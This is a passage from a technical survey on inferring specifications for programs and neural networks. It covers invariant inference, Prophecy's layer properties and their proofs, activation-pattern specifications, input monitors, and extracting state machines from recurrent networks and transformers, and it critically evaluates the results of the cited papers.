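Even a good test suite can fail to rule out a false property if it omits one documented case. For example, the property that exposed the bug in the sum of squared errors was that the result is at least 0. According to its documentation, the method returns NaN ("not a number") if there are too few observations, and in Java "NaN ≥ 0" is false. The property is therefore false in that case, yet Arvan and colleagues found no violation in the corrected program's entire test suite. Oca also proposed a version that allows NaN, and a single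 test with too few observations would have distinguished the two.

Daikon never found the payment system's rule for withdrawals because it had no template for it. The rule requires a valid user, an open session, an existing, open account, a positive amount and sufficient funds, which is more variables than a Daikon template can relate. A language model can propose such a rule. Alternatively, *Inferring Better Contracts* (Wei, Furia and colleagues, 2011) uses the simple contracts programmers have already written in the code to infer more sophisticated ones.

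A richer specification language also produces more properties that hold only by coincidence. According to *Fuzzing Class Specifications* (2022), a substantial number of SpecFuzzer's random candidates may survive only because no test refutes them. The tool therefore groups the surviving candidates and ranks them with mutation testing, which adds small artificial bugs to the program and checks which properties detect them.

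When a tool fails to infer a rule, poor recording is easy to mistake for a lack of tests. The payment system rejects many invalid requests by throwing an exception, which ends a method early. Daikon inferred no rules about these cases, although 53 of the 140 tests consisted of invalid requests. Logs can also leave out necessary information. He and colleagues note that an incomplete sequence of log messages can make it impossible to reconstruct what a program did, and that developers who filter messages by importance may lose ones that someone rated too low. But recording everything slows the program, and most of the messages will be irrelevant to any particular problem.

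Buggy runs are the hardest source of error to correct, because the evidence is wrong. Discarding unusual traces helps only if bugs are rare. Otherwise, finding the mistake requires a source other than the runs, such as documentation, a failing test or the developers.

In their experiment on real Python bugs, Yang and colleagues also added Daikon's invariants to the properties from a language model, which made the results worse. The share of programs in which the faulty line ranked first fell from 38.4% to 31.1% with gpt-oss-120b and from 24.6% to 22.6% with GPT-5.5. The added invariants were often violated at places unrelated to the bug.

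## Rules over neuron activations that predict a network's output

Prophecy is the closest counterpart to Daikon for neural networks. It runs a trained network on many inputs, records the activations in a layer, and looks for conditions on them that always led to a particular output. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the finished tool.

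Daikon's users supply only a program and its tests. Prophecy's users also state a property of the network's output, such as "the answer is the digit 5", and the tool infers conditions inside the network that lead to it.

### Layer properties

The 2019 version records only whether each unit (or neuron) is on, meaning that its activation is positive, or off, meaning that it is 0. A pattern σ lists some units of a layer with a required state for each and ignores the rest. An input X satisfies the pattern, written σ(X), if all the listed units have the required states when the network runs on X. With F(X) for the network's output and P for the output property, σ is a layer property for P if

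for every input X: σ(X) ⟹ P(F(X))

The arrow means "implies", so the pattern is a precondition and P is a postcondition. The support of a pattern is the number of recorded inputs that satisfy it.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, two outputs and four units in two layers. With the units named a1, a2, b1 and b2, it computes:

```
a1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
a2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
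b1 = max(0, 0.5·a1 − 0.2·a2)
b2 = max(0, −0.5·a1 + 0.1·a2)
y1 = b1 − b2
y2 = b2 − b1
```

The network outputs "class 1" if y1 is greater than y2. One layer property for this output is "a1 on, a2 off", which means that a1 is positive and a2 is 0. Then b1 is 0.5·a1, which is positive, and b2 is 0, so y1 is positive, y2 is negative, and the output is class 1. The property holds for every input with x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

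Both conditions, a1 on and a2 off, are necessary. The input (4, 3) turns both neurons on, and the network doesn't predict class 1. The input (−1, 0) turns both off, so every later value is 0 and the outputs tie.

"b1 on, b2 off" is also a layer property, and it covers more inputs, such as (1, 0), but it does little more than restate y1 > y2. Patterns closer to the output tend to cover more inputs but explain less.

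### Finding patterns with a decision tree

Daikon can test every instance of its templates, but a layer has far too many patterns for that. In a layer of 50 units, each unit can be required to be on, required to be off or left free, which gives 3^50 patterns, or about 7 × 10²³. Prophecy therefore fits a decision tree, a standard machine-learning method that considers only a few of them. For the small network, five inputs give this table:

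| Input (x1, x2) | a1 | a2 | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

The algorithm splits the inputs by the unit whose state best separates "yes" from "no", and then splits each group again. Here it splits by a1 first, and the only input with a1 off is a "no". It then splits the other four by a2. Both inputs with a2 off are "yes", and of the two with a2 on, one is "yes" and one is "no".

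Each path from the top of the tree to a final group is a pattern. Prophecy keeps only pure paths, whose final group contains a single answer, so for class 1 it keeps "a1 on, a2 off" with a support of 2. At this stage the pattern is only a likely layer property, like one of Daikon's likely invariants. Prophecy ranks the patterns by support and can measure their precision and recall on held-out data (inputs it did not use to build the tree), but it has no filter for coincidences. It can also use a solver to try to prove the patterns.

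### A proof about an aircraft network

A network of this kind has no loops, so the solver doesn't need an inductive invariant. The difficulty is the number of cases, because each unit can be on or off. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that solvers can give exact answers to such questions for piecewise-linear networks, which include networks of these units, but that tools often compute looser bounds to save time. A pattern helps the solver by fixing the state of many units in advance.

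Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. One version uses 45 neural networks, and they analyzed one with six hidden layers of 50 units each. This network takes the distance between two aircraft and their directions and speeds, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

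Activations were recorded for 384,221 inputs. Building the decision trees took about 45 seconds per layer. In the fifth layer, the best-supported pattern for "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 inputs, or 28%.

They then used the pattern as a halfway point in a proof. The goal was to show that the network answers "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is 36,000 to 60,760 feet away, off to one side or behind, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, with both speeds in given ranges. Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, took about 31 minutes to prove this directly. With A for the condition on the inputs and B for the answer, the alternative is to prove two simpler statements:

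- A ⟹ σ, which involves only the first five layers
- σ ⟹ B, which involves only the layers after the pattern if the solver treats the fifth layer's values as free

The solver didn't prove σ ⟹ B for the original pattern, even though 109,417 inputs supported it. The researchers strengthened the pattern until it constrained 48 of the layer's 50 units. Prophecy's first step in such cases is to add the units that had the same state in every supporting input. Proving σ ⟹ B then took 5 minutes and proving A ⟹ σ took 2, for a total of 7 minutes instead of 31. Building the trees for all layers had taken another 4.5 minutes, but other proofs can reuse them.

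The result covers every input in the stated region, although only 195 recorded inputs fell within it. The strengthened pattern also guarantees the output "clear of conflict" outside this region, for any input that puts the 48 units in the required states.

The method was harder to use on two larger regions because the pattern covered only 5,276 of 7,618 recorded inputs in one and 256 of 441 in the other. The researchers had to divide these regions into pieces and prove the pieces in parallel. For one region, this took about an hour for the covered part and up to 2 hours 10 minutes for the rest, while the direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. For the other, it took 6 minutes for the covered part and up to 1 hour 30 minutes for the rest, compared with 5 hours for the direct proof. Running the proofs in parallel accounts for part of the time saved.

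### Properties that experts could read

A list of 48 unit states is hard for a reader to interpret, so Gopinath and colleagues also looked for conditions on the inputs. Fixing the state of every unit up to some layer makes the network up to that layer a linear function, and the inputs that satisfy the pattern form a region with flat sides. A solver can then find a box inside that region, which gives a range for each input. The team proved 3,600 such properties of the aircraft network, taking about a minute for each.

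One analysis started from an input with the other aircraft 48,608 feet directly behind. It found that the network outputs "clear of conflict" at any speeds if that distance and the two angles stay fixed. The system's experts confirmed that this property was correct and new to them. They could compare it with the intended behavior because the inputs are a few familiar quantities. A property that gives a range for each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit is much harder to judge.

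Fixing so many units also makes the properties very specific. In a small network for handwritten digits, one such property for the digit 5 covered one image out of 60,000. A pattern over just six units of the seventh layer covered 5,145 images of the digit 6.

Patterns can also save computing time. If an input satisfies a pattern in an early layer of a digit classifier, the program can return the predicted digit without running the remaining layers. Using patterns that were at least 98% accurate on validation data saved 22% of the running time but reduced accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%, which means about 70% more errors.

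### What the proofs about digits cover

The 2025 tool can also use thresholds on the activations instead of on/off states. Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate it on a network that ends with a layer of 32 units and a layer of ten. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. All three of the rules they print had 100% precision on the training images:

| Rule for | Layer | Training images covered | Test precision | Test recall |
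|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified 2s | 32 units, on/off | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correctly classified 5s | 10 units, thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| Misclassified images | 32 units, thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% |

A solver called Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds. But the ten-unit layer appears to be the output layer, with one score per digit. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6, and it caps the score for 9 at 2,664 and the other scores at values below 1,779. These thresholds alone guarantee that 5 outscores every digit except 9. The solver only had to show that 9 never has the highest score, which reveals almost nothing about how the network recognizes a 5.

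The rule for 2 uses the earlier layer, which makes it more informative and harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou showed that none of the digits from 4 to 9 can score higher than the digit 2 when the rule holds, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. This rules out six wrong answers but doesn't prove that the network answers 2. About one in 19 of the test images that matched the rule was not a correctly classified 2.

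Both results hold only for inputs within a box, which Prophecy computes from the training images that support the rule. For every pixel and every unit of the layer, it takes the lowest and highest values among those images, and the solver considers only inputs within all of these ranges. If a corner pixel was blank in all 4,332 images, the proof doesn't apply to an image of a 5 with a gray dot in that corner, even if the image satisfies the rule.

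If the solver fails, Prophecy narrows the layer's values to those of one supporting image. If that fails too, it also narrows the pixels to that image's values. This last step always succeeds because it covers a single image whose answer is already known. A "proved" rule can therefore cover a large region or only one image, depending on when the procedure stopped.

Prophecy's example of a network that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing section shows a different limit. The tool inferred rules for when the prediction is within 0.192 of the correct value, but no solver could prove them because the correct value is unknown for inputs outside the data. Gopinath and colleagues therefore replaced the property with a weaker one, that the prediction stays within 0.192 of the range of predictions for the supporting inputs. This property compares the network's predictions only with each other, so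 a network could satisfy it even if every prediction were wrong.

### Activation patterns for a whole class

Most proofs about image classifiers concern robustness, meaning that the classifier's answer stays the same if every pixel of a given image changes by at most some small amount. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, object that such a specification covers almost none of the images a network will process in use. The largest change allowed in a 2021 verification competition was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel.

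They propose neural activation patterns as specifications instead. A pattern can include units from all layers, and mining it takes only counting. For a given digit, a unit must be on if it was on for at least a share δ of the training images of that digit, and off if it was off for at least that share. The pattern ignores all other units. For the digit 1, a network with four layers of 256 units gave these results on the test images:

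| δ | Images of 1 that satisfy the pattern (of 1,135) | Other images that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter, because more units qualify and an image has to match all of them. With δ = 0.99, each unit may exclude up to 1% of the training images, and together the units exclude 16% of the test images.

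Marabou proved that the network outputs 1 for every possible image that satisfies the pattern with δ = 0.99, with no box restricting the inputs. These images include 84% of the test images of a 1, but also any meaningless image that happens to satisfy the pattern. Geng and colleagues call the pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit, which seems too generous because satisfying the pattern doesn't show that an image contains a 1.

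The results were much weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The proofs hold only for images that satisfy the pattern and lie close to a given photograph, and they rule out only one of the nine wrong answers. With pixel changes of up to 0.12 and δ = 0.9, the proofs succeeded for three of seven photographs.

A pattern may contain many units that the proof doesn't need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove units one at a time and put a unit back if the proof fails without it. Houdini also works by deletion, but it deletes candidates that it can't prove, which leaves a weaker result. Here each deletion removes a precondition, so the result becomes stronger and covers more inputs.

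For the digit 0, the procedure used 751 solver calls to reduce the pattern from 751 units to 480, which raised the share of test images the pattern covers from 72% to 99%. A faster version that removes random groups of units made 33 calls and stopped at 532 units and 93% coverage. Even the smaller patterns are much too long for a person to read, and they may not be minimal, because the procedure also keeps a unit if the solver takes more than five minutes.

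Proofs were infeasible for VGG-19, a photograph classifier with 8,192 units in the layers studied. The researchers instead tested its patterns on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. None of these images matched the patterns. But only about 40% of the ordinary training images in the patterns' classes matched them, so failing to match was common anyway. The two standard attacks used to create the adversarial examples were also designed only to change the network's answer, not to keep the pattern intact.

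### Monitors for unusual inputs

A program can also check activations while a network is in use and warn about unusual ones. The simplest monitor would record the lowest and highest value of each activation and warn when a new input falls outside a range. This applies Daikon's range template to every unit, and it could give frequent false warnings when there are many units. After n ordinary inputs, the next one is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values of an activation, so the probability that it is a new minimum or maximum is 2/(n + 1), or less if values repeat. With 60,000 recorded inputs and 10,000 activations, there would be about one out-of-range activation for every three ordinary inputs on average.

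*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible monitor for detecting adversarial examples. It learns the typical distribution of activations in each layer for ordinary inputs, and how the active units in one layer typically relate to those in the next. These are probability distributions, so a single input can only be more or less unusual under them. The paper calls them "invariants", but they are not invariants in the strict sense. They also describe a set of ordinary inputs rather than the network, which is what a layer property describes.

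NIC detected over 90% of the adversarial examples from each of 11 attacks. It wrongly flagged under 4% of ordinary inputs in most cases, but up to 15% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These attacks were not designed to evade NIC, but Ma and colleagues also tried one that was, with full knowledge of the monitor. On MNIST, this attack still succeeded, but it had to change the images 1.4 times as much and took 1,200 times as long.

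Other monitors try to predict ordinary mistakes. SelfChecker, the tool in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021), estimates from each layer's activations which class an input most resembles, and raises an alarm if most of the layers it uses disagree with the network's final answer. It caught 60.56% of wrong answers and raised false alarms for 2.04% of correct ones. At these rates, it would raise about 30 justified alarms and 19 false ones per 1,000 inputs for a network that is right 95% of the time, and about six justified and 20 false for a network that is right 99% of the time.

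*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared SelfChecker, Prophecy and DeepInfer, which infers conditions on the input by working backward from the output. The researchers gave Prophecy examples of correct and incorrect answers, then judged each new answer by a vote of the rules in each layer. DeepInfer generally did best. Two of Prophecy's developers took part in the study, so it was not biased toward a rival tool. The researchers found it hard to reproduce the published results of SelfChecker and DeepInfer, and even harder to run the tools on other data. SelfChecker and DeepInfer used the same names for measures they calculated differently, so earlier figures may not be comparable.

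### Rules for features of an image

In a variant of Prophecy called Feature-Guided Analysis, the rules predict whether an image has some feature, such as a pedestrian. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, replicated it independently. They had to rewrite the code, which was not public, and use other data. For each feature they kept the pure rule that covered the most training images, and averaged the results over the features:

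| Study | Images | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Airport runways | 77% | 62% |
| Original | Street scenes | 74% | 32% |
| Replication | Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 60% |
| Replication | Tissue samples from lymphomas | 99.4% | 46% |

The replication's precision was probably higher because its features were easier to predict. In the original study, the networks had not been trained to detect features such as a shadow on the runway. In the replication, every feature was one of the network's own classes or a group of them, such as "6 or 9". At least eight of the 14 digit rules also used the values of the output layer. For the tissue samples, the researchers kept only image patches that the published network classified with a score above 95%, and used its predictions as the labels.

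The runway results also show how badly a rule can fail when data are scarce. The dataset had only 450 images, and a two-condition rule for runways without skid marks was right for every training image it covered but for none of the test images.

### Rules for when CLIP is wrong

The 2025 paper also applies Prophecy to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the caption that fits best. Gopinath and colleagues recorded its activations at one point in its 18th layer, where each image produces 257 × 1,024 = 263,168 numbers. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP classifies an image correctly.

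CLIP correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 images of cars and trucks, so there were few mistakes to learn from. The experiment used 97 misclassified images and 400 correctly classified ones. Prophecy found a rule with six conditions that predicts correct answers and one with three conditions that predicts mistakes. Both had 100% precision on the training images, but on the test images precision fell to 67% for the first rule and 36% for the second.

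The paper doesn't state how many images of each kind were in the test set, but its other figures determine this. The rule for correct answers covered 277 training images, which were 92.33% of the correct ones, so there were 277 / 0.9233 = 300 correct training images. The rule for mistakes covered 21, or 43.75%, so there were 21 / 0.4375 = 48 mistakes. That leaves 100 correct answers and 49 mistakes for the test. The first rule's test recall of 69% means that it covered 69 of the 100 correct answers, and its precision of 66.99% means that it covered 103 images in all:

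| Test images | CLIP correct | CLIP wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the rule for correct answers | 69 | 34 | 103 |
| Do not satisfy it | 31 | 15 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 149 |

CLIP was right about 100 of the 149 test images, so always predicting "correct" would be right 67.1% of the time. The rule for correct answers did no better, since it was right for 67.0% of the images it covered. It covered 69% of CLIP's correct answers and also 69% of its mistakes, so knowing that an image satisfies the rule doesn't help predict whether CLIP was right. The rule for mistakes covered 11 test images, four of which were mistakes, while 11 images picked at random would include 3.6 mistakes on average.

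Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules "show potential" for capturing what drives CLIP's behavior. The test results give no support for this, and the size of the data explains why. Suppose that none of the 263,168 activations had anything to do with mistakes. For a given activation, the probability that the five training images with the lowest values are all mistakes would be

(48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) / (348 × 347 × 346 × 345 × 344) ≈ 0.00004

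The same applies to the five highest values. Of the 526,336 lowest or highest groups, about 22 would consist entirely of mistakes by chance. Each would give a rule with one condition, a support of five and 100% training precision. There are far more possible rules with several conditions. The earlier bound for many candidates guarantees nothing here, because it would allow a six-condition rule to fail on more images than CLIP got wrong.

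The layer may still contain information about CLIP's mistakes, but finding it would take many more examples of them or far fewer variables. Single activations may also be the wrong variables, since a network can spread one concept over many units.

In an appendix, Gopinath and colleagues try to improve the rules by separating four cases: cars and trucks, each classified correctly or incorrectly. All four rules again had 100% training precision:

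| Case | Test images of this kind | Test images covered by the rule | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, misclassified | 21 | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Car, correct | 50 | 44 | 26 (59%) |
| Truck, correct | 50 | 46 | 27 (59%) |
| Truck, misclassified | 28 | 7 | 3 (43%) |

The rules for mistakes covered too few images to judge. The rules for correct answers look better than chance, because correctly classified cars and correctly classified trucks each make up only a third of the test images, but this may be because the rules distinguish cars from trucks. Knowing only that an image showed a car, one could guess that CLIP had classified it correctly and be right for 50 of 71 images, or 70%. The same guess for trucks would be right for 50 of 78, or 64%. Both guesses are better than the rules.

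## Extracting state machines from recurrent networks and transformers

A trained neural network can take the place of the queried system in active learning. A network that accepts or rejects strings of symbols always starts from the same state and gives the same answer to the same string, so a membership query only requires running the network on that string. The equivalence query is again the hard part, but a network has an advantage over a bank card or a printer because anyone who has its weights can inspect its internal state after every symbol.

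### Partitioning the states of a recurrent network

A recurrent network keeps a state vector, typically hundreds of numbers, and computes a new vector from the old one and the next symbol. A final step turns the last vector into "accept" or "reject". The vector is all that carries over from earlier symbols, so two strings that lead to the same vector get the same answer if the same symbols follow them. The network is therefore already a state machine, but with far too many states to list.

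Methods from the 1990s grouped a recurrent network's state vectors by dividing the range of each number into equal intervals. For a vector of 50 numbers, even two intervals per number give 2^50 regions. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this partitioning on their own networks. After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete state machine, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states. Their method starts with a single region that contains every state vector and splits a region only when a pair of strings requires it.

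For a network trained on the earlier file rule, L\* might propose the machine with the states Closed, Open and Error. The method then explores the machine and the network in parallel, shortest strings first, and records which machine state each region corresponds to. If the two classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample.

A second kind of conflict arises when one region corresponds to two machine states. The empty string puts the machine in Closed and "open" puts it in Open, but at first both vectors lie in the same region. Some continuation must distinguish the two machine states. One is "close", which the machine forbids from Closed and allows from Open. The method therefore runs the network on "close" and on "open, close":

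- If the network and the machine disagree on either string, L\* receives that string as a counterexample and corrects the machine.
- If they agree on both, the region is too coarse. A standard classification algorithm draws a boundary between the two vectors, and the exploration restarts with one more region.

The process ends when the machine and the partition agree. Every counterexample is genuine, because the method resolves each disagreement by checking the network's output, and every state in the final machine is needed to account for actual strings. But the machine and the partition can agree and still both be wrong about the network, because the method works out each region's transitions from a single vector. To make this less likely, the first split divides the space along ten dimensions at once, into up to 1,024 regions.

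Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct machine for all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of simple rules about strings of zeros and ones, in under two seconds each. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated machines with five or ten states. In 36 cases, extraction recovered exactly the machine that had generated the training data. In one case, it stopped too early, at a two-state machine that matched its network poorly.

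### Errors behind perfect test scores

One network learned to accept strings that contain some 1s, then some 2s, and so on up to some 5s, with letters anywhere in between. It classified all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed the intended seven-state machine. A random test would probably have confirmed it, but the partition search continued for another 85 seconds and found that the network wrongly accepts "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

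More such strings followed, and the machine had grown to 118 states when the 400-second time limit expired. It agreed with the network on all the training strings. It describes, at least approximately, what the network does, including where that differs from the seven-state machine the researchers wanted.

Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, also had perfect scores on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no error in 400 seconds. The test set was unlikely to expose this mistake because the researchers had created the invalid addresses in both sets the same way, by making a few random changes to valid ones. The method never found a usable machine for this network. Its last complete proposal had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing on the training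 set. Extraction can therefore expose a network's errors even when it yields no specification.

### Transformers carry no single state vector

Large language models are transformers, which don't compress the past into one vector. At each position, a transformer's attention step computes a weighted average over vectors from other positions. In a model that generates text, these are the current position and all earlier ones:

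output at position n = (Σ vᵢ · e^(qₙ·kᵢ)) / (Σ e^(qₙ·kᵢ))

Here vᵢ and kᵢ are vectors computed from position i, and qₙ, a vector computed from the current position, determines how much weight each position gets. The next position has a different q and uses all the earlier vectors again, so the information carried forward grows with the length of the string. Two strings could produce the same vector at their last position and still lead to different answers when the same symbols follow, which is impossible in a recurrent network.

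Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a recurrent network can compute this average exactly by keeping running totals of the two sums. However, the totals depend on qₙ, which comes from the last symbol, so the network has to start again from the beginning with a new q when another symbol arrives. The totals therefore produce only one output and can't serve as a state for every continuation.

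### A stand-in network or direct queries

Two 2024 papers dealt with this difficulty in different ways. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then applied the 2018 method to that network. Their transformers were versions of BERT, a model that adds a marker to each string and classifies the string from the marker's final vector. The recurrent network learned to reproduce both the transformer's answers and this vector.

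The extracted machine describes the stand-in, so its agreement with the transformer has to be measured separately. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 16 languages, including the Tomita languages, brackets nested to a limited depth, and binary numbers divisible by 2, 3, 4 or 5. The transformers learned 11 of them. For those 11, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on 95% to 100% of strings, including 100% for eight of the languages.

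For four of the other five languages, agreement was only 69% to 76%. The fifth was parity, the language of strings with an odd number of ones. There, the stand-in agreed with the transformer on 49.9% of strings, but the machine extracted from the stand-in agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. The transformer may have given nearly every string the same answer, which a trivial machine happened to match. Whatever the reason, the machine can't have described the stand-in faithfully.

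When the transformers failed to learn the intended rule, the extracted machines had around 30 states, although a few would have been enough for that rule. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformers memorized long patterns. This evidence is weak because the extra states may come from the stand-in rather than the transformers. For divisibility by 3, the machine's output differed from the transformer's on 31% of strings.

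In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) object to the stand-in for this reason and query the transformer directly. A Moore machine is a state machine in which each state has an output, which can be something other than "accept" or "reject". They base the partition on the vector from which the transformer computes its output. The transformer doesn't compute each such vector from the previous one, so the method follows a transition by running the transformer again on the longer string.

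They trained small one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols, with three runs for each of seven languages, and tested them on strings of 100. Agreement is the share of the last ten positions at which the machine and the transformer gave the same output:

| Language | Correct machine recovered | Agreement with the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Only ones | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Starts with a one | 2 of 3 | 65% |
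| Moves on a line of two squares | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Moves on a line of three squares | 3 of 3 | 95% |
| Brackets, depth 1 | 3 of 3 | 99.6% |
| Brackets, depth 2 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Odd number of ones | 2 of 3 | 50% |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method recovers the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. But the method also recovered the correct machine in two of the three parity runs, where the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and did no better than chance at the end of the test strings. The search evidently stopped before it reached strings long enough for the transformers to fail on, so recovering the intended machine is not evidence that a network implements it.

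The training task also made extraction easier. In these runs the transformers learned to output the correct machine's state after every symbol, so the states could be read directly from the outputs. If several states share an output, as when the model outputs only "accept" or "reject", the final vector may not contain enough information to distinguish them.

In a second experiment, transformers trained only on strings of ones, with no forbidden examples, never learned to reject anything after a zero. The extracted machines lacked the error state and agreed with the transformers at every tested position. This shows that the method can recover what a network learned even when that differs from the intended language.

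### Learning from answers alone

The methods so far all use activations, including the stand-in method, although Zhang and colleagues describe their transformer as a black box. Activations make the search for counterexamples much more efficient. For one network trained on balanced brackets, Weiss and colleagues obtained a machine that was correct up to a nesting depth of eight when they searched with their partition, but only up to two when they used random sampling.

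The final machine still relates only inputs to outputs. Unlike a layer property, it contains no condition on the activations, and it doesn't show that the network works by moving between the regions of the partition.

A method that needs only a model's answers also works when the weights are secret. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, Da Silva and Yovine (2026) describe such a method for languages with nesting. It learns a grammar, which can describe brackets nested to any depth, and uses random tests instead of searching through internal states. On a transformer trained on balanced brackets, it produced exactly the right grammar, with two rules.

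However, the algorithm they started from assumes, without checking, that the network rejects every unbalanced string. When they added queries about unbalanced strings, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001. The learner had chosen these strings, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often the transformer fails on unbalanced strings in general. But the two-rule grammar was correct only for balanced inputs, which makes it useless as a specification of a bracket-checking program.

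### States and algorithms in pretrained language models

All of these networks were trained on one small artificial language. Two studies from July 2026 look for similar structure in pretrained language models, but neither extracts a complete state machine.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on long sequences of symbols from 75 hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a state machine that moves between states at random and emits a symbol from each, so an observer sees only the symbols. The study compared the language models' predictions of the next symbol with the best possible predictions. In most cases, the language models' predictions approached the optimum as the sequence grew longer.

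The optimal method keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol. This belief can take infinitely many values even with only four hidden states, so in general no finite machine can reproduce the optimal predictions exactly. The question is whether language models use this method or a simpler one.

Dai and colleagues first tested whether a linear formula could calculate the belief from a layer's activations in Qwen3-1.7B, and it could, often from the earliest layers on. They then replaced activations with those from a different sequence and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly. For processes with slowly changing states and noisy symbols, it did not when they replaced activations in the first few layers, even though the belief was already present there. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was easy to calculate from the activations, but the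 interventions failed completely. Activations can therefore contain information that the model doesn't use for its predictions.

A prediction from a weighted combination of the last few symbols had the strongest effect across conditions of all the candidate quantities. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the optimal method with a limited window. If the weights were fixed, a finite machine could do the same by using the contents of the window as its state. With four symbols and a window of four, it would need at most 4⁴ = 256 states. But the language model must estimate the weights from the sequence in its prompt, so they change as the sequence grows, and a machine would also have to track them. The researchers found something closer to the fixed case in a small transformer trained on a single process with three symbols. Its output weights closely matched those of a fixed-window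 predictor.

The other study, *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2026), is mainly a conjecture that a language model reuses one internal component, a "lifted state", for all the inputs it treats as the same case, much as a state machine gives indistinguishable prefixes a single state. If so, changing the model's answer for some of those inputs should also disturb its answers for the rest.

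They tested this prediction on seven models with a labeling task in which multiples of 2 and 5 were positive and multiples of 3 were negative. Multiples of 4 did not appear at first, and the models mostly labeled them positive, like other even numbers. The researchers then taught the models that multiples of 4 are negative, while repeating the earlier examples. Accuracy fell on the other even numbers. It fell less on multiples of 5, although those were also positive.

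The hypothesis predicts this result, but so do simpler explanations. Multiples of 4 and other even numbers all end in an even digit, and the multiples of 5 in the test did not, so any learner that generalizes by similarity might make the same mistakes. Park and Choi measured only the models' answers and acknowledge that they have not identified any lifted states.

### Vocabulary, memory and complexity

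Weiss and colleagues experimented with alphabets of at most 38 symbols. A language model's alphabet is its vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words), often 50,000 or more. Learning a machine with 100 states over 50,000 tokens could take about 500 million membership queries by the bound for L\*, not counting any search for counterexamples.

The answers are also probabilities, and two prefixes almost never give exactly the same ones. Treating similar probabilities as equal doesn't divide prefixes into clear groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, 0.50 matches 0.54 and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 doesn't match 0.58. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, therefore define a stricter grouping that extends the Myhill–Nerode theorem to probabilities. Their algorithm can learn a language model if there are finitely many of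 these groups. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) applies active learning to language models whose output is restricted during generation. Restricting the output to a few symbols makes the problem smaller, but the learned automaton then describes the model only under that restriction.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a different way to extract a machine with weighted transitions. They would fill a table with the model's output for every combination of a prefix and a continuation up to some length, then use linear algebra to find a small machine that approximates the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two-token prefixes alone require 2.5 billion rows, and the table has as many columns. They have not tried the method on a real transformer.

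Finite state machines also have limited memory, so none can check brackets nested to any depth. From their bracket networks, Weiss and colleagues therefore extracted a series of machines, each correct to one more level of nesting than the last. A grammar can handle unlimited nesting, but not every task that needs unbounded memory. A language model with a fixed context length has bounded memory, and *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that such a model is equivalent to a finite state machine. The proof uses one state for every possible context, which comes to about 10^4,699 states for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens.

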